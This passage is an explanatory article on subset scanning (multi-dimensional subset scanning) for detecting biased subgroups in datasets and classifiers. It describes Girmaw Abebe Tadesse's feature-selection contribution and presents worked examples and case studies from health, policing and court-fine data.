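# Girmaw Abebe Tadesse and subset scanning for finding bias in data and classifiers

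## What problem does subset scanning address, and what was Tadesse's part in it?

Subset scanning is a family of methods that search a dataset for the subset of records with the strongest evidence of deviating from an expectation, such as an overall average or a model's prediction. It began as a way to spot disease outbreaks. Researchers have since applied it to data about people and to classifiers (here, programs that estimate how likely an outcome is for each record), to look for groups whose outcomes differ from the average or from the model's predictions. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a computer scientist now at Microsoft, worked on subset scanning at IBM Research Africa in Nairobi with Skyler Speakman, Celia Cintas, William Ogallo and others.

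An auditor looking for bias usually picks a few groups beforehand, most often by sex or race, and compares how a classifier treats them. The comparison can come out clean even though the classifier fails everyone in some combination of those groups. *humancompatible.detect Toolkit for Bias Detection* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that accepts the same proportion of each age group and each race, yet rejects all young blue people. It is easy to find numbers that fit. Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, and the lender accepts these:

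| | Young | Old | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 of 20 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
| Green | 30 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 140 |
| Both races | 30 of 60 | 70 of 140 | 100 of 200 |

Exactly half of the applicants in each age group and each racial group get a loan. Someone who checks age and then race therefore finds nothing wrong, even though none of the 20 young blue applicants gets a loan.

Checking every combination of attributes as well is impractical because there are too many. A subgroup here is the set of records that share a stated combination of attribute values, such as "aged under 50 and has cancer". The description may also allow several values of the same attribute, such as two separate age bands. Zhang and Neill (2017) worked out how fast the number of subgroups grows in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. An attribute with five values offers $2^5 -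 1 = 31$ ways to choose at least one of them, so four such attributes give $31^4 = 923{,}521$ subgroups. A fifth such attribute raises the total to about 28.6 million.

An auditor who could check every subgroup would still have to distinguish bias from chance. In almost any subgroup the observed rate differs a little from the predicted one, and among a million subgroups some will differ a lot by chance. Zhang and Neill therefore ask whether a subgroup deviates significantly more than one would expect from an unbiased classifier.

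### Expected outcomes and fairness metrics

*Predictive bias* is a gap between the outcome rate a model predicts for a subgroup and the rate observed in that subgroup. For example, a hospital classifier might estimate each patient's probability of an emergency readmission within a month. If its estimates average 0.30 for a subgroup of 200 patients, the hospital should expect 60 readmissions. If 90 of the patients are readmitted, the classifier has underestimated the subgroup's risk.

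An analyst can also make the comparison without a classifier, by taking the overall readmission rate as the expectation for every patient and looking for subgroups whose rates differ from it. Tadesse and his colleagues call this *automatic stratification*, or AutoStrat. When the expectation comes from a classifier's predictions, the search is called a *bias scan*. A bias scan points to a fault in a model, while automatic stratification points to a difference in the data, which may or may not be related to unfairness.

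Most fairness audits instead start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on the basis of which law or ethics forbids unfair treatment. They then calculate a group-fairness metric, a number that compares a model's predictions or errors between groups chosen in advance. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives every patient a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital offers extra care to those at 0.8.

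| | Patients at 0.8 | Of these, readmitted | Patients at 0.2 | Of these, readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 men | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 |

*Demographic parity* requires the hospital to select the same share of each group. The classifier fails this test because it selects 50% of the women and 20% of the men.

*Equalised odds* requires a classifier to select different groups at equal rates among people who turn out to have the outcome, and at equal rates among people who turn out not to. The classifier also fails this test. Of the patients who come back, the hospital had selected 40 of 50 women (80%) but only 16 of 32 men (50%). Of those who stay well, it had selected 10 of 50 women (20%) and 4 of 68 men (about 6%).

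*Calibration* requires predicted risks to match the actual rates in each group. The classifier meets this requirement, because 80% of the women and 80% of the men with a predicted risk of 0.8 come back, as do 20% of each with a predicted risk of 0.2.

Calibration is the closest of these to predictive bias, because it also compares predictions with outcomes. But Zhang and Neill use "predictive fairness" to mean comparable predictions between groups that someone already cares about, and "predictive bias" to mean a mismatch between a subgroup's predictions and its outcomes. A classifier can be calibrated for women and for men and still be badly wrong about women over 80 with diabetes.

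An auditor who thought to check women over 80 with diabetes could compute any of these metrics for them. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) acknowledges this but argues that the approach does not scale to the number of possible subgroups, so biases against combinations of groups often go unaddressed. Subset scanning is an attempt to find the affected subgroups without the auditor having to name them first.

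### From disease outbreaks to classifiers

The core algorithms come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Daniel Neill worked on disease surveillance. The task was to find the places and health-data streams that together suggested an emerging outbreak. This resembles the audit problem because health officials compare the expected and actual levels for each place and stream without knowing in advance which combination to watch.

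According to *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021), subset scanning methods all use a function to score how strongly a subset departs from expectation, and they search for the subset with the highest score. The function must have a property called linear-time subset scanning, which lets a computer find that subset without trying every one. In 2013, Neill, McFowland and Zheng extended the approach to data with several attributes, creating multi-dimensional subset scanning (MDSS).

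Zhe Zhang and Neill then applied MDSS to classifiers in a paper they first circulated in 2016, using the classifier's predicted probabilities as the expectation. They introduced a score for predictive bias, proved that it allows the fast search, and tested significance by repeating the search on data simulated as if the classifier were correct. Their main demonstration used COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. Other researchers adapted subset scanning to clinical trials, to find patients who respond unusually to a treatment, and to records of routine medical care.

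Speakman, who took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon, connects this work to Nairobi. He and Tadesse are co-authors of most of the IBM papers on scanning for bias. Tadesse did not invent the core algorithm, and his papers do not claim that he did. In *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups in tabular data*, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022) describe MDSS as an existing method, which they use to detect subgroups after running their own procedure.

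### What Tadesse contributed

Tadesse came to the subject from computer vision. According to Microsoft's *Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*, he wrote his PhD at Queen Mary University of London on recognising human activities from wearable cameras, then worked at Oxford on deep learning for medical diagnosis before joining IBM. In 2021 he was second author of two medical papers from the IBM group. Ogallo led one, on medication and hospital readmission in diabetes care. Hannah Kim led the other, which used subset scanning to detect skin images unlike those a model was trained on.

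Tadesse's clearest individual contribution is a way to shorten the list of attributes before the scan starts, and he is first author of both papers on it. Tadesse, Wanjiru and colleagues presented an early version in January 2022, in *Sparsity-based Feature Selection for Anomalous Subgroup Discovery*, and tested it on intensive-care records. His paper with Cintas, Ogallo and Speakman followed in March. It used different formulas and added insurance claims as a second dataset.

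The March version works in two steps. It first measures how strongly each value of an attribute goes with the outcome, using a statistic called Yule's Y. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of people who have the value, with and without the outcome, and $c$ and $d$ the corresponding numbers among everyone else. Then

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. In the hospital example, 50 of 100 women and 32 of 100 men come back, so for the value "female" $Y$ is about 0.19. The second step looks at how unevenly these coefficients are spread across the attribute's values, using the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. An attribute ranks high if a few of its values stand out from the rest. Only the attributes at the top of the ranking go into the scan.

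On the insurance data, Tadesse and colleagues cut detection time by a factor of 16 by keeping only 18.3% of the attributes, and the scan still picked out nearly the same records. The filter also avoids training a separate model to choose attributes, which several rival techniques require.

In a bias audit, this shortcut can miss bias because it judges each attribute on its own. In the loan example above, young and old applicants have the same acceptance rate, and so do blue and green ones. Yule's Y is therefore zero for every value of both attributes, and an analyst who relied on the ranking could discard age and race before the scan combined them. The shortcut can still help, since many real deviations show up in single attributes, but it is weakest when a deviation appears only in a combination of attributes, which is the reason for scanning combinations.

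Tadesse's other papers on bias were more of a group effort. He co-wrote "Systematic Discovery of Bias in Data" (2022) and "Detecting Systematic Deviations in Data and Models", published in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in February 2023. He is also the third of five authors on *Beyond Protected Attributes*, a 2022 workshop paper that compares several subgroup-detection methods on three datasets. ML Anthology's *Oshingbesan, Adebayo* lists them as Adebayo Oshingbesan, Winslow Georgos Omondi, Tadesse, Cintas and Speakman, so the credit for leading the paper belongs to Oshingbesan.

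### Bias as something to discover

In their *IEEE Computer* article, Tadesse and his coauthors treat bias as a systematic deviation that an analyst should set out to discover, and they regard manual checks of hand-picked groups as undisciplined. They hold this position jointly, so it should not be attributed to Tadesse alone.

In their March 2022 paper on feature selection, Tadesse and colleagues write that people who explore data by hand favour some hypotheses and ignore others, tend to stop at the first "significant" pattern, and see patterns that aren't there. They want a method that handles many attributes at once and depends less on people to pose the questions, "as this transfers our bias". It should also put the pattern with the most evidence first and guard against false discoveries.

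This is a persuasive criticism of manual auditing. An auditor who tries one group after another and reports whichever looks worst has no good way to tell how surprising the result is, whereas a search with a fixed procedure can at least be tested as a whole. It is less clear that the method removes human judgement, because someone still decides which attributes to record, how to divide age into bands and which outcome counts. *Beyond Protected Attributes* takes a more moderate position, calling for a balance between exploratory and confirmatory analysis.

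Equating bias with deviation also gives the word a broader meaning than usual. Tadesse and colleagues' examples of deviations in healthcare include erratic data annotations, vulnerable groups, groups at the least risk and treatments that work differently for different patients. Few people would call all of these bias in the moral or legal sense. If one subgroup of intensive-care patients dies more often than average, the most likely explanation may be that they were sicker on arrival. A scan can find the subgroup, but that doesn't show whether anyone has treated its members unfairly, and the list of protected attributes is still relevant to deciding that.

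### Tadesse's work since IBM

Tadesse is now a principal research scientist and manager at Microsoft's AI for Good lab, where he leads the Africa team, according to Centring Data in African AI's *Speakers*. His recent work on representation concerns places more than people. In *Local vs. Global* (2024), Tadesse, Robinson and colleagues tested three global land-cover maps in Murang'a county, Kenya. Such maps label each patch of ground as cropland, trees, buildings and so on. Tadesse and his colleagues attribute the maps' poor accuracy in Africa partly to a lack of representative training data. A journal version of the paper followed in 2025.

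The team trained a local model and compared its map with the global ones, using a separate set of expert labels for buildings and cropland. For cropland, the local map reached an $F_1$ score (a measure that combines missed areas with false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.905, against 0.628 for the best global map. The team cautions that the figures rest on a small number of hand-drawn labels and that checks on the ground are still necessary. They also cite earlier work that had found the same global maps more accurate worldwide and in Europe, so here too accuracy was respectable on average but poor in one part of the data. This time the researchers did not need a scan to find the county, because they had chosen it beforehand at the suggestion of the Kenya Space Agency.

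## How does the scan find one subgroup among trillions?

Nine attributes with five values each define $31^9$ subgroups, or about 26 trillion. MDSS avoids checking them all by using a shortcut to find the highest-scoring set of values for a single attribute.

### The score

Zhang and Neill score a subgroup $S$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \left[ \log(q) \sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S} \log(1 - p_i + q p_i) \right]$$

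The sums run over the records $i$ in the subgroup. $y_i$ is 1 if the record has the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the expected probability of the outcome. $q$ multiplies the expected odds, $p_i/(1-p_i)$. If $q$ is 2, an expected probability of 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 0.33 (odds of 2 to 4).

The formula compares two explanations of the outcomes. Either the expectation is right for everyone, or the true odds in this subgroup are $q$ times the expected ones, which turns each $p_i$ into $qp_i/(1-p_i+qp_i)$. A record with the outcome is $q/(1-p_i+qp_i)$ times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. For a record without the outcome, the ratio is $1/(1-p_i+qp_i)$. Multiplying the ratios together and taking the natural logarithm gives the expression in brackets, and the scan uses whichever $q$ makes it largest. The scan considers only values of $q$ above 1 when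 looking for subgroups whose risk a model underestimates, and only values below 1 when looking for overestimated risk.

The hospital subgroup from earlier has 200 patients, a predicted readmission rate of 0.30, and 90 readmissions instead of the expected 60. When all records have the same predicted rate, the best $q$ is the observed odds divided by the predicted odds, which here is 1.91. The score is 9.96, so the outcomes are about 21,000 times ($e^{9.96}$) as likely with the higher odds as with the predicted odds.

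A subgroup half as big with the same rates would score half as much, about 5.0. If the subgroup keeps its 200 patients but has only 75 readmissions, half the original excess, the score drops to 2.6, roughly a quarter of the original. The score depends on both size and deviation, so a large subgroup can outrank a small one that deviates much more. Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants. A group of 20 with no acceptances scores 13.9, while a group of 2,000 with an acceptance rate of 44% scores 14.4. The scan would rank the larger group first because the score measures how strong the evidence for a deviation is, not how much the deviation hurts people. Most people would be more worried about the smaller group.

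A real example comes from the Adult dataset, an extract of US census records that researchers often use to test classifiers. In one portion of it, 3,846 of 16,281 people (23.6%) earn over \$50,000. Using that rate as the expected rate for everyone, a scan for groups with unusually few high earners picks out the 8,532 people who are not listed as a husband or wife and have no capital gains. At that rate, about 2,015 of them would earn over \$50,000, but only 403 (4.7%) do. The best $q$ is about 0.16, so their odds of a high income are about a sixth of the expected odds. The first term of the score is $403 \times \log(0.160) \approx -737.8$. The second sum is about −1,886.4, and subtracting it gives a score of about 1,149.

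### The shortcut for one attribute

Suppose an attribute has five values, A to E, with 100 records each, and the expected rate is 0.20 throughout. The scan is looking for higher rates than expected. There are 31 ways to choose at least one value, but the scan can sort the values by their observed rates and test only the five sets that start from the top:

| Value added | Records with the outcome, of 100 | Set tested | Rate in the set | Score |
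|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | A | 45% | 15.9 |
| B | 35 | A, B | 40% | 20.9 |
| C | 22 | A, B, C | 34% | 16.0 |
| D | 15 | A to D | 29% | 9.7 |
| E | 8 | A to E | 25% | 3.7 |

The winner is the set of A and B. None of the other 26 combinations, such as A with C, can beat it.

This is because, for any fixed $q$ above 1, the score is a sum with one contribution from each value, so the best set contains exactly the values whose contributions are positive. With the same expectation $p$ for every record, a contribution is positive when the value's observed rate is higher than $\log(1-p+qp)/\log(q)$. This threshold is the same for all five values, so the ones that pass it are always at the top of the sorted list. This holds for every $q$, including the best one, which isn't known beforehand.

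In the example, the best $q$ is 2.67 and the threshold is about 29%. Value C falls below it, even though its rate of 22% is above the expected 20%. Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* the advantage of using one $q$ for the whole subset. If each element had its own multiplier, anything slightly above its expectation would join the subset, and the scan would fit noise.

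This is the linear-time subset scanning property. Neill (2012) proved it in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* for a large class of scores, including several common in disease surveillance. With $N$ elements, the scan evaluates $N$ subsets instead of $2^N$. Sorting takes slightly more than linear time, but that hardly matters for an attribute with a few dozen values.

When a classifier supplies the expectations, $p_i$ differs from record to record and the values no longer share a threshold. Speakman and colleagues show that the shortcut still works if the scan sorts values by $q_{\max}$, the cut-off above which a value's contribution turns negative. This works because if a value belongs in the best set, so does every value with a higher $q_{\max}$.

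Sorting by the ratio of observed to expected cases can give the wrong answer here. Speakman and colleagues give an example with three elements, using a related score in which $q$ multiplies the expected count instead of the odds:

| Element | People | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

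The best subset is elements 1 and 3, which a search in order of the ratio would never test. Element 1 is so large that it brings $q$ to 4.97. At that value, nearly all 40 people in element 2 should be cases, but only 25 are. Element 3 should have about 20 cases, and the 12 observed are closer to 20 than to the original expectation of 4 on the score's scale. Zhang and Neill proved that their score, which applies $q$ to the odds, has the additive form this argument depends on.

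### Searching several attributes

The shortcut solves the problem for one attribute. MDSS extends it by repeating these steps:

1. Start from some subgroup, such as everyone or a random choice of values for each attribute.
2. Pick an attribute, drop any restriction on it, and keep the restrictions on all the others.
3. Use the shortcut to find the best set of values for that attribute among the remaining records.
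4. Do the same for every other attribute in random order, then start another round.
5. Stop when a full round no longer improves the score.
6. Restart from another random subgroup, and keep the best result from all the starts.

For example, suppose a hospital's classifier predicts a readmission rate of 0.30 for everyone, and each cell below represents 100 patients:

| | Readmitted, with diabetes | Readmitted, without diabetes |
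|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 | 28 |
| 50 to 79 | 32 | 28 |
| 80 and over | 55 | 30 |

The whole dataset scores 2.1. The scan first looks at age and keeps only patients aged 80 and over, of whom 42.5% come back. The score rises to 7.0. Within that age band, the scan then looks at diabetes and keeps only the patients who have it, which raises the score to 13.5. It returns to age, this time among patients with diabetes, but adding either of the younger bands would lower the score, so the search stops at patients aged 80 and over with diabetes.

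No step can lower the score, because the current set of values is always among the options. With nine attributes of five values each, one round tests 45 sets, whereas an exhaustive search would test 26 trillion subgroups.

Each step finds the exact optimum for its attribute, but the search as a whole may not find the best subgroup. It stops when changing any single attribute can't improve the subgroup, even though changing two at once might. It can also stall at the start if no attribute shows anything by itself. Random restarts reduce these risks but don't remove them, so Zhang and Neill describe their method as finding the most biased subgroup "approximately". An auditor can't rule out a biased subgroup just because the scan didn't find one.

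### Where the expectation comes from

The search works the same way whatever the source of $p_i$, but the source determines what a deviation means.

When the expectation is the overall average, as in the Adult example, much of what the scan finds will be familiar. For example, people with no capital gains are less likely to have a high income.

A model trained on the same data gives a more demanding comparison. It has already had a chance to learn the patterns in those records, so a deviation is something it failed to learn. Zhang and Neill are concerned with such failures, which can occur when a classifier is too inflexible to predict well for some subgroup or when its training favoured overall performance. For example, if an ordinary logistic regression has a term for every value of every attribute and no penalty on the size of the coefficients, its predictions for each value add up exactly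 to the observed outcomes in the training data. A scan of that data will then find nothing in any single value, so anything it finds must involve a combination of values. A very flexible model, by contrast, can memorise its training data, including the noise. Its predictions then match the outcomes almost everywhere, and a scan of that data may find nothing even if the model does badly on new people.

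A deviation has more possible causes if the model was trained on data other than the data being scanned. For example, one hospital might build a readmission model, and a second hospital might scan the model's predictions for its own patients. If a subgroup has more readmissions than predicted, the model might be flawed. But those patients might also be sicker in ways the data don't record, or the second hospital's staff might count readmissions differently. The gap matters to someone deciding whether to use the model there, whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause.

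### Keeping the description short

Without a complexity penalty, the search tends to return long descriptions, because even chance differences nearly always let it raise the score a little by adding or removing a few values. The penalty discourages such additions by deducting points for each one.

In the example with values A to E, adding B to A raises the score by only about 5 points. If the scan subtracts 6 points for every value in the description, A alone scores 9.9 and A with B scores 8.9, so the scan now returns A. Zhang and Neill's milder penalty for each attribute depends on how many of its values the description lists, and is zero if the description lists only one value or allows them all.

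With a penalty, sorting is no longer enough, because a value may contribute positively only within some range of $q$. Speakman and colleagues solve this by finding where each range begins and ends. The ranges for $N$ values have at most $2N$ endpoints, and the best set stays the same between neighboring endpoints. The scan therefore has to test at most $2N$ sets, or ten for an attribute with five values.

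There is no correct size for the penalty. In a scan for subgroups of COVID-19 patients with unusual rates of intubation, a high penalty produced a description with one value, and lowering the penalty produced descriptions with 2, then 6, then 15. A doctor can act more easily on a description with one or two values than on one with 15, which is also more likely to include some values by chance. Zhang and Neill suggest comparing the score with the complexity of the description and looking for the "elbow", the point beyond which extra detail adds little to the score.

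Their results on the COMPAS risk scores show that shortening a subgroup's description can lower its score only slightly. For one subgroup, the penalty cut the number of attributes from four to two and lowered the score from 28.6 to 24.5. For another, it cut the number from five to three and lowered the score from 17.0 to 16.0. Race was among the attributes dropped in both cases. That simplification is reasonable if race adds little to the evidence, but an auditor particularly interested in race should look at the longer description too.

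### Testing for chance

The usual tables for significance tests are valid only if the analyst chose the subgroup before seeing the outcomes, so they don't apply to the top score from a scan.

The randomisation test deals with this by repeating the search on data that contain no real deviation. For each record, a computer draws a new outcome at random using the expected probability, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 has a 30% chance of readmission in the simulated data. It then runs the whole scan on these data and records the top score. After at least 100 replicas, the analyst compares the real top score with the simulated ones. If 2 of 100 replicas match or exceed the real score, the p-value is $(2+1)/(100+1)$, or about 0.03. The smallest p-value that 100 replicas can give is about 0.01, so getting a smaller one requires more replicas. Because every replica goes through the same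 search, the test accounts for the number of subgroups that the scan could have picked.

A low p-value only rules out the hypothesis used in the simulation. When the expectation is the overall average, the hypothesis is that everyone has the same chance of the outcome, which is rarely true of people. Almost any large dataset will contradict it, so in automatic stratification the p-value is much less interesting than the subgroup itself. The simulation also treats records as independent. Neill, McFowland and Zheng (2012), in *Fast subset scan for multivariate event detection*, make a similar assumption about streams of health data and acknowledge that it may not hold. In hospital records, the same patient may appear several times, which makes the real data vary more than the simulated data and the p-value come out too low.

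A significant subgroup can still have an exaggerated effect size. The scan picks subgroups for their high scores, and a subgroup is more likely to score highly if chance has increased its deviation. Suppose 20 subgroups of 100 people all have a true rate of 20%. The highest observed rate will typically be about 27%, and in a new sample that subgroup's rate will tend to fall back to 20%. The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when the deviation is real. Zhang and Neill checked for this by holding out half of each dataset. As they expected, the significant subgroups from the first half were biased in the same direction in the second half, but by less.

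An auditor should therefore search one part of the data and measure the gap on another. This matters most for small subgroups that barely pass the test. In the Adult example, chance could explain little of a 19-percentage-point gap among 8,532 people.

### The code in AI Fairness 360

Anyone can run a bias scan with AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that began at IBM and offers fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias. According to its documentation, the scan takes a table of attributes, the true outcomes and, optionally, a model's predictions. Without predictions, it uses the overall average outcome instead. Each run looks for predictions that are either too high or too low, and the user chooses which.

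By default, the scan makes ten random starts and uses the score described above. Other scores handle outcomes such as costs or lengths of stay. The default penalty is practically zero ($10^{-17}$), so descriptions are likely to be long unless users change it.

The scan works with categories, so the user first has to divide numbers such as age into bands. Each attribute should also stay in a single column. Many machine-learning programs require "one-hot" columns, which replace an attribute such as race with a separate yes-or-no column for each value. The scan would treat those columns as unrelated attributes and could return a meaningless subgroup, such as people who belong to two races in a dataset that allows only one. Someone who trained a classifier on one-hot columns should therefore convert them back before scanning.

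AIF360's *Getting Started* shows that the scan returns only the subgroup and its score. The documented settings don't include a significance test, so users have to write the loop for the randomisation test themselves. Without this test, a score is hard to interpret, because what counts as high depends on the number of records and attributes. For the check on held-out data, AIF360 does provide a function that scores a subgroup the user specifies, without searching.

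The toolkit is still popular but is rarely updated. piwheels' *aif360* dates the latest release, version 0.6.1, to 8 April 2024, and DepScope still listed it as the newest more than two years later. Figures from 2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* show about 21,600 downloads a month, 210 open issues and only two code changes in a year. The toolkit officially supports Python 3.8 to 3.11, so auditors with a newer version may need to install an older one to run the scan.

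## What have the scans found?

Tadesse and his colleagues have mostly scanned for unusual outcomes in data. Only a few of their scans test a classifier.

### A model of COVID deaths

The IBM group's clearest example of a bias scan tested a logistic regression that estimated each COVID-19 patient's risk of dying in hospital. The scan compared those estimates with the actual deaths and picked out cancer patients under 50. The model predicted 80.4 deaths among them, but 195 died.

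Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this big. If the predicted risks were right, the number of deaths would have a standard deviation of at most 9, and the excess is almost 13 times that.

The error arose because the model had no term for the combination of age and cancer. A logistic regression multiplies the odds of death by one factor for each characteristic, so without that term, it has to use the same factor for cancer at every age. Suppose cancer really multiplies the odds by 6 in younger patients and by 1.5 in older ones. If most of the cancer patients who die are older, the fitted factor will be close to 1.5, and the model will badly underestimate the risk to younger patients with cancer.

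Checking age and cancer separately might not reveal the problem, because an unpenalised regression with a term for each gets the total deaths for each right on its own training data. On that data, it would predict about 115 too many deaths among older cancer patients and another 115 too many among younger patients without cancer, which would offset the 115 deaths it missed.

The remedy is to add a term for being under 50 with cancer. A more flexible model might have learned the interaction without that term, so this example doesn't show how often classifiers in real use fail this way.

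### Police stops and court fines

The remaining scans of people's records don't involve a classifier. *Systematic Discovery of Bias in Data* (Wamburu, Tadesse and colleagues, 2022) used the Stanford Open Policing data, a public collection of US police traffic-stop records. A scan of such records can look for groups whom officers search or arrest unusually often after a stop, but it can't show whether officers were biased in choosing whom to stop, because the records include only drivers they stopped.

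Speakman later worked with Lara Yejas, Joshi and others, but not Tadesse, on a study of court fines and fees. *Racial and Neighborhood Disparities in Legal Financial Obligations in Jefferson County, Alabama* (2024) compared people facing the same charge, so that the seriousness of the offence would not distort the results. It used three attributes of the person and four of the neighbourhood, which define 5,103 subgroups, few enough that a computer could have checked them all.

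The largest disparity was for first-degree possession of marijuana. Black men aged 30 to 54 were 41% of the 194 people charged, but 85% of those who owed more than \$2,337, a threshold selected by the scan. The odds of owing that much were 9.8 times as high inside the subgroup as outside it (the odds ratio). But the published percentages imply that only about 20 people owed that much, about three of them outside the subgroup, so the odds ratio is very imprecise.

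For bad checks, by contrast, the scan of 800 people charged picked out middle-aged men from affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods, with a ratio of 4.67 for owing more than \$803. The amount owed depends partly on the size of the check, and Lara Yejas and colleagues suggest that these men had written bigger ones. If so, few people would call the difference bias, but the score alone could not have distinguished this case from the marijuana one.

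### Students and knee patients

*Beyond Protected Attributes* includes a scan of student records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Students with a high course load who did not come from the most prosperous tenth of UK regions were 2.3 times more likely to fail or withdraw. That risk was 37% lower for those from Ireland or Wales. If the reduction applies to the full 2.3, they were still about 1.45 times as likely as others to do so.

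The effect of course load is easy to understand, since a student who takes on more work has more to drop. The advantage of being from Ireland or Wales is harder to explain. It might be due to differences in courses or support, or to chance, and is worth checking in another year's records before anyone acts on it.

Tadesse also co-wrote *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, which covers US insurance claims from 337,078 people with knee osteoarthritis. About 4% of them had a major joint replacement in 2019. The scan used that average as the expected rate and found a subgroup of 135,115 patients with a rate of 6%, compared with 3% for everyone else. The patients in this subgroup were aged 55 to 64, lived in the West, South or North Central region, and had one of five employment statuses, such as full-time work or early retirement.

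The paper then tries to work out which attributes matter most by swapping one value in the description for another and scoring the new subgroup. Replacing the age band with most of the others made a significant difference. The paper concludes that if members of the subgroup had been in one of those other age bands, "there would not have been a major joint replacement surgery". That doesn't follow, because changing the age band in the description selects different patients, whose surgery rate doesn't show what would have happened to the original ones.

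### Multimorbidity in Kenya and South Africa

The group's work on health data has continued since Tadesse left IBM. *Sub-population identification of multimorbidity in sub-Saharan African populations* (Oshingbesan, Kamp and colleagues, 2025) looked for groups in which many people had at least two of four conditions: high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular disease. Tadesse is one of the paper's 17 authors.

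They scanned survey data on people aged 40 to 60 at two sites, using each site's average multimorbidity rate as the expected rate. In Agincourt, South Africa, 16.4% of 1,377 participants had multimorbidity, compared with 9.7% of 1,777 in Nairobi.

In Agincourt, the simplest high-risk subgroup was people aged 53 or over with a waist of at least 95 cm. Of these people, 34.5% had multimorbidity, compared with about 13% of everyone else, which makes their rate about 2.7 times as high. The paper describes them as "3.57 times more likely" to have multimorbidity, but 3.57 is the odds ratio.

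The authors then tested each description at the other site, which is a stronger check than a p-value from the original data. Nine of the ten descriptions still picked out people with a significantly higher or lower risk. Five of them show how much the estimates could change:

| Found in | Subgroup | Odds ratio there | Odds ratio at the other site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agincourt | Aged 53 or over, waist at least 95 cm | 3.57 | 4.19 |
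| Nairobi | Women aged 54 or over | 4.91 | 2.13 |
| Nairobi | Thicker artery walls, more triglycerides (a blood fat), higher waist-to-hip ratio | 5.82 | 3.23 |
| Agincourt | Aged 57 or under, thinner artery walls, fewer triglycerides, waist at most 78 cm | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Agincourt | More visceral fat, waist at most 78 cm, lower waist-to-hip ratio | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Only the last description failed. Each of the two low-risk groups from Agincourt seems to have contained only one person with multimorbidity, so their odds ratios of 0.04 were unlikely to last. All five Nairobi results also weakened in Agincourt, as one would expect of effects found by searching. But the three high-risk descriptions from Agincourt had slightly stronger effects in Nairobi.

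Oshingbesan and colleagues also argue that the scan found a riskier group in Nairobi than the usual breakdown by age and sex would. The group with thicker artery walls had a multimorbidity rate of 33.1%, against 29.5% for women aged 54 or over, and the two groups shared only 28 people. But each group had only about 130 to 150 people, so the difference in rates could easily be due to chance. There is a stronger case that the scan found a second high-risk group, largely separate from the older women. That is not very surprising, since thick artery walls are themselves a sign of cardiovascular disease.

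### A trial with no average effect

BetterBirth was a trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, of coaching in the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers 28 essential practices. Researchers randomly assigned 120 health facilities either to receive the coaching or to carry on as usual. The checklist changed what staff did but not the main outcome, which combined deaths with serious complications in mothers. According to *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, the rate was 15.1% with the coaching and 15.3% without it.

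To look for an explanation, the trial's researchers tested how 30 facility characteristics related to each health outcome, then repeated the analysis for the period of intensive coaching (Delaney, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Unpacking the null*). Delaney later joined the IBM group for a scan (Tadesse, Delaney and colleagues, 2022, *Principled Subpopulation Analysis of the BetterBirth Study*). The IBM group reports a subgroup in which 2.6% of newborns died in the checklist arm and 3.7% in the control arm.

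The group uses this result to argue against strict pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to certain comparisons before they see the outcomes. A plan stops them from trying comparisons until one looks significant, but it also excludes any subgroup that nobody thought of in advance, which is a real loss in a trial with more than 150,000 births. A scan also has some protection against chance findings from many comparisons, because its significance test repeats the whole search.

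The standard objection is that a subgroup found after a null result is probably a product of chance, and that researchers who hoped the treatment would work have a motive to keep looking. If the checklist made no difference on average, any subgroup that benefited must be balanced by others that did worse, yet reminding staff to wash their hands seems unlikely to harm newborns. That argument is weaker if the subgroup is small. If it made up a tenth of all births, a reduction of 1.1 percentage points in its death rate would lower the overall rate by only 0.11 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

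BetterBirth randomised whole facilities, and births in the same facility share staff and local conditions, so the significance test is an adequate answer to the objection only if it doesn't treat every birth as independent. Even with a suitable test, it is sensible to treat the subgroup as a hypothesis to name in the pre-analysis plan for the next trial, so researchers can use scanning without giving up such plans.

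More recent evidence suggests another explanation for the null result. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) pooled BetterBirth with trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. It found no difference in mortality overall, but 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births in the months when observers were watching staff. The stillbirth result only just passed the correction for multiple tests. If it is real, the benefit may depend more on whether staff use the checklist than on which mothers they treat. This doesn't settle whether the IBM subgroup is real, because the stillbirth result concerns a different outcome and most of the births come from the same Indian trial.

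### Testing Tadesse's shortcut

Tadesse's method for shortening the list of attributes is called SAFS, for sparsity-based automatic feature selection. Once it has Yule's Y for each of an attribute's $C$ values, it sorts these coefficients from lowest to highest, $o_{(1)}$ to $o_{(C)}$, and calculates their Gini index:

$$\eta = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{o_{(i)}}{\lVert o \rVert_1}\left(\frac{C - i + \frac{1}{2}}{C}\right)$$

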